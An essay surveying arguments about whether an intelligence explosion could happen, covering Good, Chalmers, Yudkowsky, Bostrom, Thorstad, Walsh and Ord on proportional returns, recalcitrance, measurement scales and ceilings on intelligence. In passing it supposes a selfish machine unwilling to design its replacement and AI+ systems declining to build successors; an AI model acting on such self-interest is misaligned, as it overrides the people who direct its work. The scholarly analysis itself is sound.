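# Structural Obstacles to an Intelligence Explosion

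## The argument for an intelligence explosion and the obstacles to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise to intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Many writers call it "the singularity", though that word can also mean, more loosely, any technological change too fast to predict or, more strictly, a moment at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). For decades, most of the discussion took place on internet forums and in popular books. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter credits the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) with the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the idea in a respected philosophy journal.

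The question has since become practical, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

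Some people who doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen expect a war, a ban or a shortage of resources to stop it. Others think it could not happen even if nothing interfered. Chalmers called the second group's reasons "structural obstacles".

### Good's argument

Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the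 last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity will, by definition, beat them at designing machines. But the definition leaves open how much better the next machine will be, and whether that machine can design a better one in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's text only implies this repetition, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work and so at AI research. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term very broadly, to cover both an AI that rewrites its own files and an AI that builds a new system, and to include loops whose gains soon die out. Recursive self-improvement can therefore happen without an intelligence explosion.

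Good himself raised two possible obstacles. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". Machines would then be good for information retrieval and rather uninspired poetry, and any explosive progress in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. He also worried that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. A ceiling would limit the machines' ability to keep improving, whereas selfishness would only make them unwilling to use that ability. Chalmers's classification of the objections makes the same distinction.

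### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a chain of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to pick a premise to deny. He uses three labels. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The chain runs like this:

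1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Every line of the argument is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These timescales are looser than Good's own prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

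Because Chalmers's timing is so generous, an objection that rules out acceleration may not refute his conclusion. David Thorstad, a philosopher who argues against the singularity hypothesis, describes it as growth at a rapidly accelerating rate that quickly leaves artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. The definition that Chan and colleagues use also requires acceleration. A steady climb from AI+ to AI++ over forty years would hardly count as an explosion under either definition, but it would satisfy Chalmers.

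Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. For the extension premise, he relies on "extendible methods", which their users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning look extendible, but sexual reproduction does not. Neither does brain emulation, because a more faithful copy of an average brain is still an average brain. However, Chalmers expects that emulated brains would speed up the search for an extendible method.

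Amplification depends on Good's loop, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans score 100 on some agreed scale of intelligence and can build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, so by the thesis the best system it can build is 10% more intelligent than the best they could build, and scores 121. At that rate, it takes 49 generations to pass a hundred times the human level, which Chalmers uses as a stand-in for superintelligence.

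The thesis matters more to Good's argument than it may seem. *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers's response to 26 commentaries on his article, includes a parody of Good based on a teacher's remark at a discussion in Berkeley that what goes for designing artificial systems may also go for teaching human ones. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Since teaching teachers is a teaching activity, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, yet the wording follows Good's almost step for step. Chalmers answers that it is far from clear that anyone can train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the brain may also impose diminishing returns. The form of Good's argument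 is not enough to establish its conclusion, so a defender has to show that designing AI differs from teaching on these points.

### What an explosion needs

Because some people doubt that "intelligence" names one measurable thing, Chalmers restates the argument without the word. In this version, an explosion needs a self-amplifying capacity, meaning one whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He gives programming ability as an example, because good programmers may be able to write a system that programs better than they do, which can then write a better one. He gives a formal proof of the argument and summarizes it as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity."

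The argument depends on correlation because few people care about programming ability for its own sake. They care about science, weapons, wisdom or happiness, and most of those capacities do not amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they rise along with a capacity that does. Manifestation means that the systems do what they are able to do.

Each of the three terms can be denied, which gives three classes of obstacle. The obstacle is structural if no interesting capacity amplifies itself. It is a correlation obstacle if some capacity does amplify itself but other capacities don't improve with it. For example, AI programmers might write ever better AI programmers without getting any better at medicine or diplomacy. It is a manifestation obstacle if the capacities are intact but go unused, for example because a nuclear war has destroyed the laboratories or governments have banned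 the research.

### The structural obstacles

Chalmers pictures possible intelligent systems as a space that designers move through, and he describes three overlapping ways their progress toward greater intelligence might fail.

*Limits in intelligence space.* Humans are already at or near the highest point there is.

*Failure of takeoff.* A takeoff point is a level of intelligence from which a system can create something more intelligent than itself. On this view, levels above the human one exist, but the human level isn't a takeoff point, so humans can't reach them.

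*Diminishing returns.* Humans can create something more intelligent than themselves, but the gains shrink from one generation to the next.

The obstacles threaten different premises, not only the amplification premise, which contains the loop. A ceiling on intelligence, for example, can defeat different premises depending on its height. If it lies exactly at the human level, machines can equal people but never exceed them, so the equivalence premise holds and the extension premise is false. If it lies a little higher, AI+ is possible, and its successors improve until they reach the ceiling. The amplification premise then fails if the ceiling is below AI++, but no premise fails if it is above. Chalmers accepts that physics sets some limit, and so does Ord, who expects any real process to depart from the mathematical models of explosive growth before they reach infinity. Ord adds that if the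 plateau lies many orders of magnitude above the starting point, explosive growth can still describe an enormous range of capabilities on the way there. The existence of a ceiling therefore settles very little, and the dispute is about how near it is.

In a failure of takeoff, people might build a machine as intelligent as themselves but find no way to build a better one, so extension fails here too. To them, this can look just like a ceiling. A designer who works by gradual improvement would get stuck at a local maximum (a peak from which every small step leads down), even if there were much higher peaks elsewhere in the space.

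Diminishing returns affect only the steps after extension. In Chalmers's example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in the series is more intelligent than its maker, but the combined gains never exceed about 21% of the starting level. In this case, Good's loop can continue forever without producing superintelligence.

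The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this possibility of convergence as an objection to Chalmers in the 2012 symposium. Chalmers replied that his argument already assumes a minimum gain for each generation, so a series of shrinking gains would count against that premise, not the argument's logic. He is right about the logic, but the premise still needs support.

The question of whether returns diminish is also too coarse. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%), intelligence has no upper limit, but it takes more than 600 generations to double from its starting level. Whether that is an obstacle depends on how long a generation takes.

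### Where the borders run

Older arguments against machine intelligence mostly fall outside this class. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine can emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. These arguments all bear on the equivalence premise. Chalmers sets most of them aside for this argument, on the grounds that an AI need not be a conventional computer and that intelligence can be measured by behaviour alone. A superintelligent system with no inner life would still transform the world. The structural objections concern later steps in the argument, so someone who grants that machines will match people at every task can still hold any of them.

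Structural obstacles are harder to distinguish from defeaters. Chalmers divides defeaters into motivational ones (nobody wants to build the next system, or somebody prevents it) and situational ones, which include disasters and limits on resources such as energy and money. In a footnote, he concedes that it is not always clear whether circumstances block a capacity or mean that it was never there, and that resource limits "might be classed on either side". He adds that this will not matter much for his purposes.

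The definition of design capacity matters more now. It determines how to classify the obstacle when a brilliant automated researcher lacks the computing power to test its ideas. If design capacity means what the researcher could build with unlimited hardware, the shortage is a defeater, and Chalmers's conclusion ("absent defeaters, there will be AI++") stays true even though progress has stopped. If it means what the researcher can build with existing hardware, progress has stopped here too, but because the capacity is missing, the obstacle is structural and the conclusion is false. Chalmers wanted to keep the notion of a defeater narrow, because a conclusion that holds unless something prevents it would be close to trivial. So the more ordinary the shortage, the stronger the case for counting it as structural.

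The four "frictions" that Chan and colleagues list in 2026 show how far the discussion has moved from Chalmers's 2010 categories, and they don't include a ceiling on intelligence. The first, diminishing returns, is structural in Chalmers's sense. Limits on computing power and data are harder to classify as structural or not. Tasks that resist automation probably belong with failure of takeoff, because the AI cannot yet create its successor alone while people still have to do some essential part of the research. The last friction is time, because some steps, such as long training runs, take months however clever the researchers are. This delay doesn't remove or block any capacity. It threatens only the "soon after" in Chalmers's argument, which he defended by assuming that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

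### Chalmers's own ranking

Chalmers does not claim to have a knockdown argument against any class of obstacle. He considers a nearby ceiling on intelligence unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had just happened to reach the top. He thinks people are probably at a takeoff point for some capacities, including programming. He calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle", but still finds proportionality somewhat plausible.

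He thinks manifestation obstacles are more likely than structural or correlation obstacles, and he tentatively considers motivational defeaters the most likely manifestation obstacles. People may decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems may decline to build successors. When he discussed deliberate prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States government would not attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would build AI+ first.

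This ranking is based on plausibility and was made when nobody could measure the returns to AI research done by AI. The symposium commentaries also did little to test it. By Chalmers's count, about seven of the 26 were wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those engaged his arguments in detail. None focused on the proportionality thesis or the structure of intelligence space. He called this a mild disappointment, since he was inclined to think the success of his arguments might depend largely on those two points.

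## The case that smarter designers build still smarter designers

Good's loop continues only if a more intelligent designer can build a correspondingly more intelligent successor. Chalmers stated this claim precisely in 2010, which makes it clear how strong the claim has to be. He offered little evidence for it, and later writers have tried either to supply that evidence or to show that it is still missing.

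### The formal argument

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system, human or artificial. A parameter G measures a capacity, such as programming ability, if systems with more of the capacity always get higher numbers. He then defines a second parameter, G′ ("G prime"), as the highest G that a system can give to anything it makes. If the best human programmers have a G of 100 and could write a program with a G of at most 110, their G′ is 110.

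He connects the two parameters by a relation called strict tracking, which makes the proportionality thesis exact. G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. So if one designer has 10% more G than another, its best possible creation has at least 10% more G than the other's best. G is self-amplifying, relative to humans, if humans can create a system with a higher G than their own and strict tracking holds for every system "downstream" of them. A system is downstream of humans if it belongs to a chain of creations that starts with them and along which G keeps rising.

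The rest of the argument is mathematical induction. Call humanity AI₀ and its first improved creation AI₁, and let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s G to humanity's. By strict tracking, the best system AI₁ can build has at least δ times the G of the best system humans can build. The best system humans can build has at least as much G as AI₁, because humans built AI₁. So AI₁ can build an AI₂ with at least δ times AI₁'s G, and the same reasoning applies to AI₂. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. Since δ is greater than 1, δⁿ eventually exceeds any number.

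With gains of 10% per generation, δ is 1.1. The logarithm of 100 to base 1.1 is 48.3, so a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The count depends heavily on δ, since the same increase would take 463 generations with gains of 1% and seven with a doubling each time.

Chalmers uses a weaker relation, loose tracking, to connect G to capacities people care about. G loosely tracks another capacity H if any given level of H is guaranteed once G is high enough. G may have to rise a great deal for H to rise a little. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, the example would need 73 generations instead of 49.

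Chalmers needs proportionality to hold only for a single class of systems, such as one family of architectures, as long as humans can create a member of the class and members can keep creating better members. It can also stop holding once G is high enough to count as superintelligence. Few people would believe the stronger claim that it holds for every possible system and all the way to infinity. H doesn't have to rise in the designers themselves, either. For example, it isn't very plausible that better designers are happier, but it is somewhat more plausible that they are better at creating happy systems, which they could do as a sideline.

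The assumption about the size of the gains can be weakened much less. Gains that halve each time stop far short of superintelligence, and even gains that shrink by only a tenth each time (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on) never take the machines beyond about 2.65 times the human level. If the gains start at 10% and shrink by a constant factor, each must be at least about 98% of the last for the total to reach a hundredfold. A slight shortfall from proportionality in every generation is therefore enough to defeat the conclusion.

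### Turing, speed and numbers

Chalmers gives only a few sentences of direct evidence for proportionality. He expects a 10% increase in capacities related to intelligence to lead to "all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs", so that the next generation gains significantly more than 10%. As an example, he compares Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of computing, with an average human. He takes the difference in their design ability to be relatively small, but describes the difference in what they designed as that between "a computer and nothing of importance".

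Chalmers also argues that if intelligence stops rising so quickly, a large increase in speed, which he counts separately from intelligence, could still produce some of the effects of an explosion. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first successor takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop this before it produced infinitely many generations.

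In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers goes further and suggests that speed and numbers alone might come very close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He says such a being would surpass humans at least as much as a human surpasses a dog, if not a mouse. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size and talent would have to work that many times faster. But the project's members also had to build reactors and separate isotopes, and faster thought would not have done either in a second. Speed and numbers can probably make up for missing intelligence more easily in mathematics than in work that depends on physical experiments.

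### Returns on reinvested thinking

Chalmers regretted that none of his commentators had taken up the proportionality thesis. A year later, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did so in a long report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats the thesis as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and then use the extra thinking these provide in the same way. The key quantity is how much thinking the AI gets back for each unit it puts in, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

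He explains the idea with the first human-made, self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron in the pile is called k. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, when short-lived fission products broke down, and without them k would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but the rate also depends on how long each generation of neutrons takes. Chalmers's induction also leaves the rate open, because it counts generations rather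 than years.

Yudkowsky says he intends a simple case to start from, not an argument by analogy, and he sketches what different values of k would mean for AI. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Someone who expects a fizzle might argue that most problems have exponentially many possible solutions to search through, so an amount of work w improves performance only by the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work and logarithms to base 10, the AI gains 3 units. If it reinvests those, it has 1,003 units, and the gain rises only to about 3.0013 and barely rises in further rounds.

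A k slightly above 1 would give "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with many intelligent people reinvesting what they discover, and on this view there is no reason for machine intelligence to behave differently from human intelligence. AI would gradually move the economy to faster exponential growth. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted economic doubling times of between a month and a year, though Hanson had not confirmed the description as fair.

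Yudkowsky argues for a k far above 1 by comparing AI with human civilization. Agriculture, science and computing each made later discoveries easier, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than civilization's. A defender of Good could use this argument to answer the parody in which superteachers train ever better teachers. A superteacher has to work with the brains the pupils already have, while a designer of AI can change the system that does the learning. This difference explains why teaching might level off when AI design does not, although it leaves open how much each change would improve the AI.

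He takes his evidence on the gains from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. (A footnote calls this "incredibly oversimplified", and a later section of the report covers it in more detail.) If the evidence is good, it suggests that improving on ape brains did not get much harder along the way. But natural selection made those improvements, and it did not become cleverer as the brains improved, so the evidence can't show what happens when each improved mind has to design the next.

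Yudkowsky acknowledges that Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, whereas nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a general AI. He proposes that people on each side write down their assumed curves of return on investment, along with the historical observations that would prove them wrong. His report does more to state the problem than to defend one value of k.

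### Bostrom's ratio

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled how fast a system's intelligence increases. In his model, the rate equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort people and machines put into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this weighted effort needed to raise intelligence by one more unit.

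This ratio can produce several kinds of growth. If optimization power and recalcitrance are both constant, intelligence grows linearly. Once the AI does most of the design work, its optimization power may rise in proportion to its intelligence, I. With constant recalcitrance, this produces exponential growth. If recalcitrance also falls in proportion to 1/I, the rate of increase is proportional to I², and intelligence in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to I, it cancels the growth in optimization power, and intelligence again grows linearly.

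Bostrom's example assumes that recalcitrance falls. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad (2024) quotes these figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to show how strong the assumption is. Bostrom didn't expect intelligence to become infinite, but he argued that a transition to superintelligence would very probably take at most months or years, and possibly only minutes, hours or days.

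He based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He supposed that, before AI contributes much to its own design, a roughly constant human effort doubles a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with the past record of chips and software. When capacity doubles at fixed intervals, the absolute gain each month keeps growing. If the effort is constant, each unit of it must add more capacity than before, which corresponds to a recalcitrance of 1/I. If an AI whose effort grows with its capacity replaces the constant human effort, capacity rises much more steeply.

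### Thorstad's charge

Thorstad argues that both philosophers give too little support for their assumptions about growth. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may get meaningfully close to the human level. But he wants evidence that high growth rates would last while intelligence increased by several orders of magnitude.

Thorstad finds only one piece of evidence in Chalmers's case for proportionality, the comparison between Turing and an average human. At best, the comparison shows that returns were high at one point in the history of computing. That point was the very beginning, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, and Thorstad grants that young fields often have constant or increasing returns. High early returns are weak evidence about returns forty generations later.

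He also thinks the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can avoid this objection by talking only about design ability, since his formal argument works for any capacity G. But then the machine has to be a good designer too, and Turing's computers designed nothing. It also isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person. What he built could be evidence that he was enormously better.

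This seems to me a decisive objection to the example, though not to the thesis.

 Proportionality could still hold for some class of AI systems, but the comparison with Turing gives no reason to believe it.

Bostrom offers more detail. He suggests that an emulated brain might run faster after its makers simplify it, that an AI might absorb the Library of Congress, and that hardware will keep improving. Thorstad finds all of this fairly plausible, but he sees no reason why such gains would be large and sustained enough to produce superintelligence. Humans already have the Library of Congress, and their gains from it have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might reach a level at which it can improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

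In the thread *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics*, a participant in an online reading group on the book concluded from the same weakness that the argument for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power, because stocks of unused hardware and unread text can each provide a boost only once. That argument is more defensible, because AI researchers that people can copy would plainly add to the effort. It then depends entirely on whether the extra effort outpaces rising recalcitrance.

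Thorstad rejects both parts of the supposition about Moore's law. He argues that doubling transistors does not double intelligence, and that the effort behind each doubling was far from constant, because ideas for better chips got harder to find. If he is right, recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's own equation may not even give exponential growth.

Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom shows only that two arguments for sustained growth are weak, which leaves the growth rate unknown. He has to rely on his separate evidence of diminishing returns to show that the hypothesis is false.

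### The choice of scale

All these arguments assume that it makes sense to say how much more intelligent one system is than another. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure.

Suppose three machines score 100, 110 and 121, each 10% more than the last. If each score is replaced with its base-10 logarithm, the same machines, in the same order, score 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The first gain is now about 2.07% and the second about 2.03%, so proportional gains have become diminishing returns. On the new scale, a hundredfold increase, from 2 to 200, would take nearly 4,800 generations. Conversely, if scores rise by a steady ten points, from 100 to 110 to 120, a new scale that doubles with every ten points turns the same progress into exponential growth.

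Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that fit the intuitive idea of intelligence well enough for a high score to count as superintelligence. This restriction is reasonable, but intuition may not be enough. A defender needs a scale on which proportionality holds and a hundredfold increase is enormous. Stretching the scale makes proportionality easier to satisfy but a hundredfold increase less impressive.

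Chess shows how much the two requirements can differ. Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess skill, are logarithms of a more basic quantity, a player's strength in the underlying Bradley–Terry model. The odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. When researchers report that chess programs have improved linearly, they mean in Elo, so the same programs have improved exponentially in strength. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds by ten, so a player with a hundred times the strength of another is rated 800 points higher. That is roughly the gap between a strong club player and the world champion, which is much smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

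This weakens one of Thorstad's other arguments. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He invites advocates of an explosion to name a plausible measure that shows exponential improvement. Bradley–Terry strength is such a measure for chess and Go, though its defenders would still have to explain why it is the right one. The argument for Yudkowsky's "fizzle" has the same problem, since it also relies on a linear return to exponential effort. But advocates cannot simply choose the scale that rises fastest. As Thorstad notes, transistor counts rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

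Ord distinguishes two difficulties in measuring intelligence. The first is that people disagree about which abilities count as intelligence, or whether it is ability at all. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, argues that it is how efficiently a system learns new skills. The second is that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine what numbers to give them. Returns could increase on one natural scale and diminish on another, and there may be no fact about which scale is correct.

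Some conclusions do hold when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without limit, so does the other. A score and its logarithm are similar in this sense. If one of them passes every finite level before a certain date, the other must do so by the same date, so switching between similar measures never changes whether growth is singular. In Bostrom's equation, for example, switching to a logarithmic scale makes his falling recalcitrance constant and makes optimization power exponential in the new score, but the curve still goes to infinity at the same moment. Switching also never changes whether progress stays below some limit forever. It can change whether growth is faster than exponential, because a quantity can grow faster than any exponential while its logarithm does not.

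It is therefore safer for Chalmers to ask which machines the process will eventually produce than whether returns diminish, because whether a later machine can do everything on a given list of tasks doesn't depend on any scale of intelligence. But he then loses the simple induction, because the step from each machine to the next relied on a ratio between their scores.

A score that is infinite on one measure can be ordinary on another. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose its chance of a mistake in each hour falls from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and finally zero. The average time between mistakes goes from 25 hours to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity, while the hourly success rate rises from 96% to 100%. Ord compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the way they measure something and disappears when they measure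 it differently.

Ord thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, is somewhat like this. It measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled human would take. The horizon has grown exponentially or perhaps faster. METR's current tasks go up to only 16 hours, but Ord's point would hold even with an endless supply of longer ones. An AI with an infinite horizon could do tasks of the kind in the test perfectly, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or creative work, and another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

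The same could happen with computing power. Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would make current systems good at everything, because much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. On other tasks, performance may level off. In Chalmers's terms, G would then go to infinity without loosely tracking H, and the explosion would leave out some of the abilities people care about. An infinite time horizon might not even contribute to the loop. Time horizon measures how long an AI can keep working, and Ord sees little reason to expect a longer one to make each round of improvement faster.

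## The view that intelligence has a ceiling or no path upward from here

Good's loop stops if there is nothing more intelligent to build, or if nobody can find a way to build it. People who cannot find a way may be stuck at a local maximum, or they may not be clever enough to build anything above their own level. In either case, a blueprint from elsewhere would let them continue, but no such blueprint could exist under an absolute ceiling.

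### How high physics and mathematics let intelligence go

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, gives six arguments against runaway growth, two of which concern ceilings. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then grow exponentially and quickly exceed the human level by orders of magnitude.

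Walsh's argument from the limits of intelligence starts with the laws of physics, which any thinking machine has to work within. Nothing travels faster than light, and nobody can know both the position and momentum of a particle exactly at the same time, or predict when a radioactive atom will decay. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who answered Walsh point by point in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), adds that physicists have worked out ultimate limits on the speed, communication and energy use of computers.

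One of these limits comes from quantum mechanics, which allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ basic operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a computer could use all the energy in a kilogram of matter (E = mc²), the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Estimates of the brain's speed vary widely, but even at a generous 10¹⁸ operations per second, the limit is more than 10³² times higher. No engineer will get anywhere near it, because a kilogram of matter that released all its energy would explode. The limit also applies only to the number of operations, and nobody knows how much intelligence a given number of operations can produce.

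Walsh suggests that intelligence may also have limits that emerge from its complexity and that nobody could deduce from the laws of physics. His example is Dunbar's number. Among primates, brain size correlates with the size of social groups, and the correlation suggests that humans can maintain at most 100 to 250 stable relationships. The example is awkward for his argument because the limit rises with brain size, and designers can build bigger machines.

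Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are at or near the limit of intelligence, or that the limit is far above them. Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be so far away that they make no practical difference. Walsh never denied this possibility, and neither of them offers evidence about how far away the limits are.

Mathematics sets limits too. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case of them, however long it runs. Others are solvable but take too long. Suppose a computer looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities by checking every possible order. If it can handle at most 20 cities, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only 22. Walsh argues that even exponential growth in performance is not enough to overcome problems like these.

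Walsh himself acknowledges that complexity results mostly describe the worst case, and that much of AI consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb, that solve such problems well enough in practice. Mathematicians have found provably shortest round trips through tens of thousands of points. But Walsh maintains that heuristics also have fundamental limits, so even a superhuman intelligence will not solve some classes of problem well.

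He is probably right about that, but a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent, as Yampolskiy points out, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Humans cannot solve undecidable problems either, yet they are more intelligent than mice. For complexity to stop an intelligence explosion near the human level, designing a better AI would have to be intractable, even approximately, and nobody has shown that it is. Yampolskiy's suggestion that quantum computers could avoid most of these limits is weaker, because a quantum computer cannot solve undecidable problems.

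### Which ceiling comes first

Ord lists several levels at which progress might stop, most of them well below the limits of physics. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or the behaviour of other agents. A lack of resources may stop progress before that limit is reached. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy, and expansion to the others would be slow, so an intelligence that needed a galaxy's resources would be a long way off.

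The technology could level off lower still, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use computing power far less efficiently than some other kind of algorithm. Training data are another limit, because they leave out much of what people know but can't put into words, along with a lot of information about context. An intelligence explosion may also stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord concludes that different intelligence explosions could end at different levels. He also warns against modelling the result as omniscient or perfectly rational, which tacitly assumes that only the highest limit matters.

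Some of these limits, unlike the speed of light, depend on the technology in use. The limits of silicon, for example, apply only to silicon hardware. An apparent ceiling for one technology may be a local maximum in the larger space of designs, and a new technology could get past it.

An absolute ceiling on intelligence matters to the argument for superintelligence only if it is low enough to prevent it, and past progress is a poor guide to how low the ceiling is. In the logistic model, the standard model of growth that levels off, the growth rate is k(1 − A/K), where A is the present level, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate without a ceiling. Growth is 99% as fast as it would be without a ceiling when A is 1% of K, 90% as fast at 10%, and half as fast at 50%. A researcher who saw steady exponential progress therefore could not easily tell whether the ceiling was a hundred times the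 current level or didn't exist.

Ord notes that in the standard economic models of AI progress, diminishing returns alone can never stop growth. He attributes this to the simple equations economists chose, and shows that slightly more flexible ones easily produce a ceiling. The lack of a ceiling in the standard models is therefore not evidence that none exists.

Chalmers doubts that a ceiling is nearby because evolution is unlikely to have stopped just below it. McDermott, who had objected that gains in intelligence might converge, agreed that it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilization were also the maximum possible. Chalmers adds that it would be just as surprising if the minimum were close to the maximum, because the space of possible computations is vast and evolution's path through it was unplanned.

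McDermott accepts that human intelligence is probably not the maximum, and the argument for this is fairly strong. A species can start building a civilization as soon as it is intelligent enough, so humans are probably not far above that minimum, and only a coincidence would put the maximum there too. But the ceiling could still be only somewhat higher, and McDermott allowed for AI+ (more intelligent than humans) while doubting AI++ (far more intelligent). Chalmers's extension of the argument is a judgement of plausibility, because the size of the space of possible systems doesn't show how intelligent the best one is.

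Chalmers has a better reason in his discussion of enhanced human brains. He expects biology to limit their speed, and thinks the brain's architecture may limit their thinking too. If such limits explain why human intelligence stopped where it did, a machine with different materials and a different design may not share them. This makes a ceiling at exactly the human level unlikely, although it doesn't show how far above that level a machine could go.

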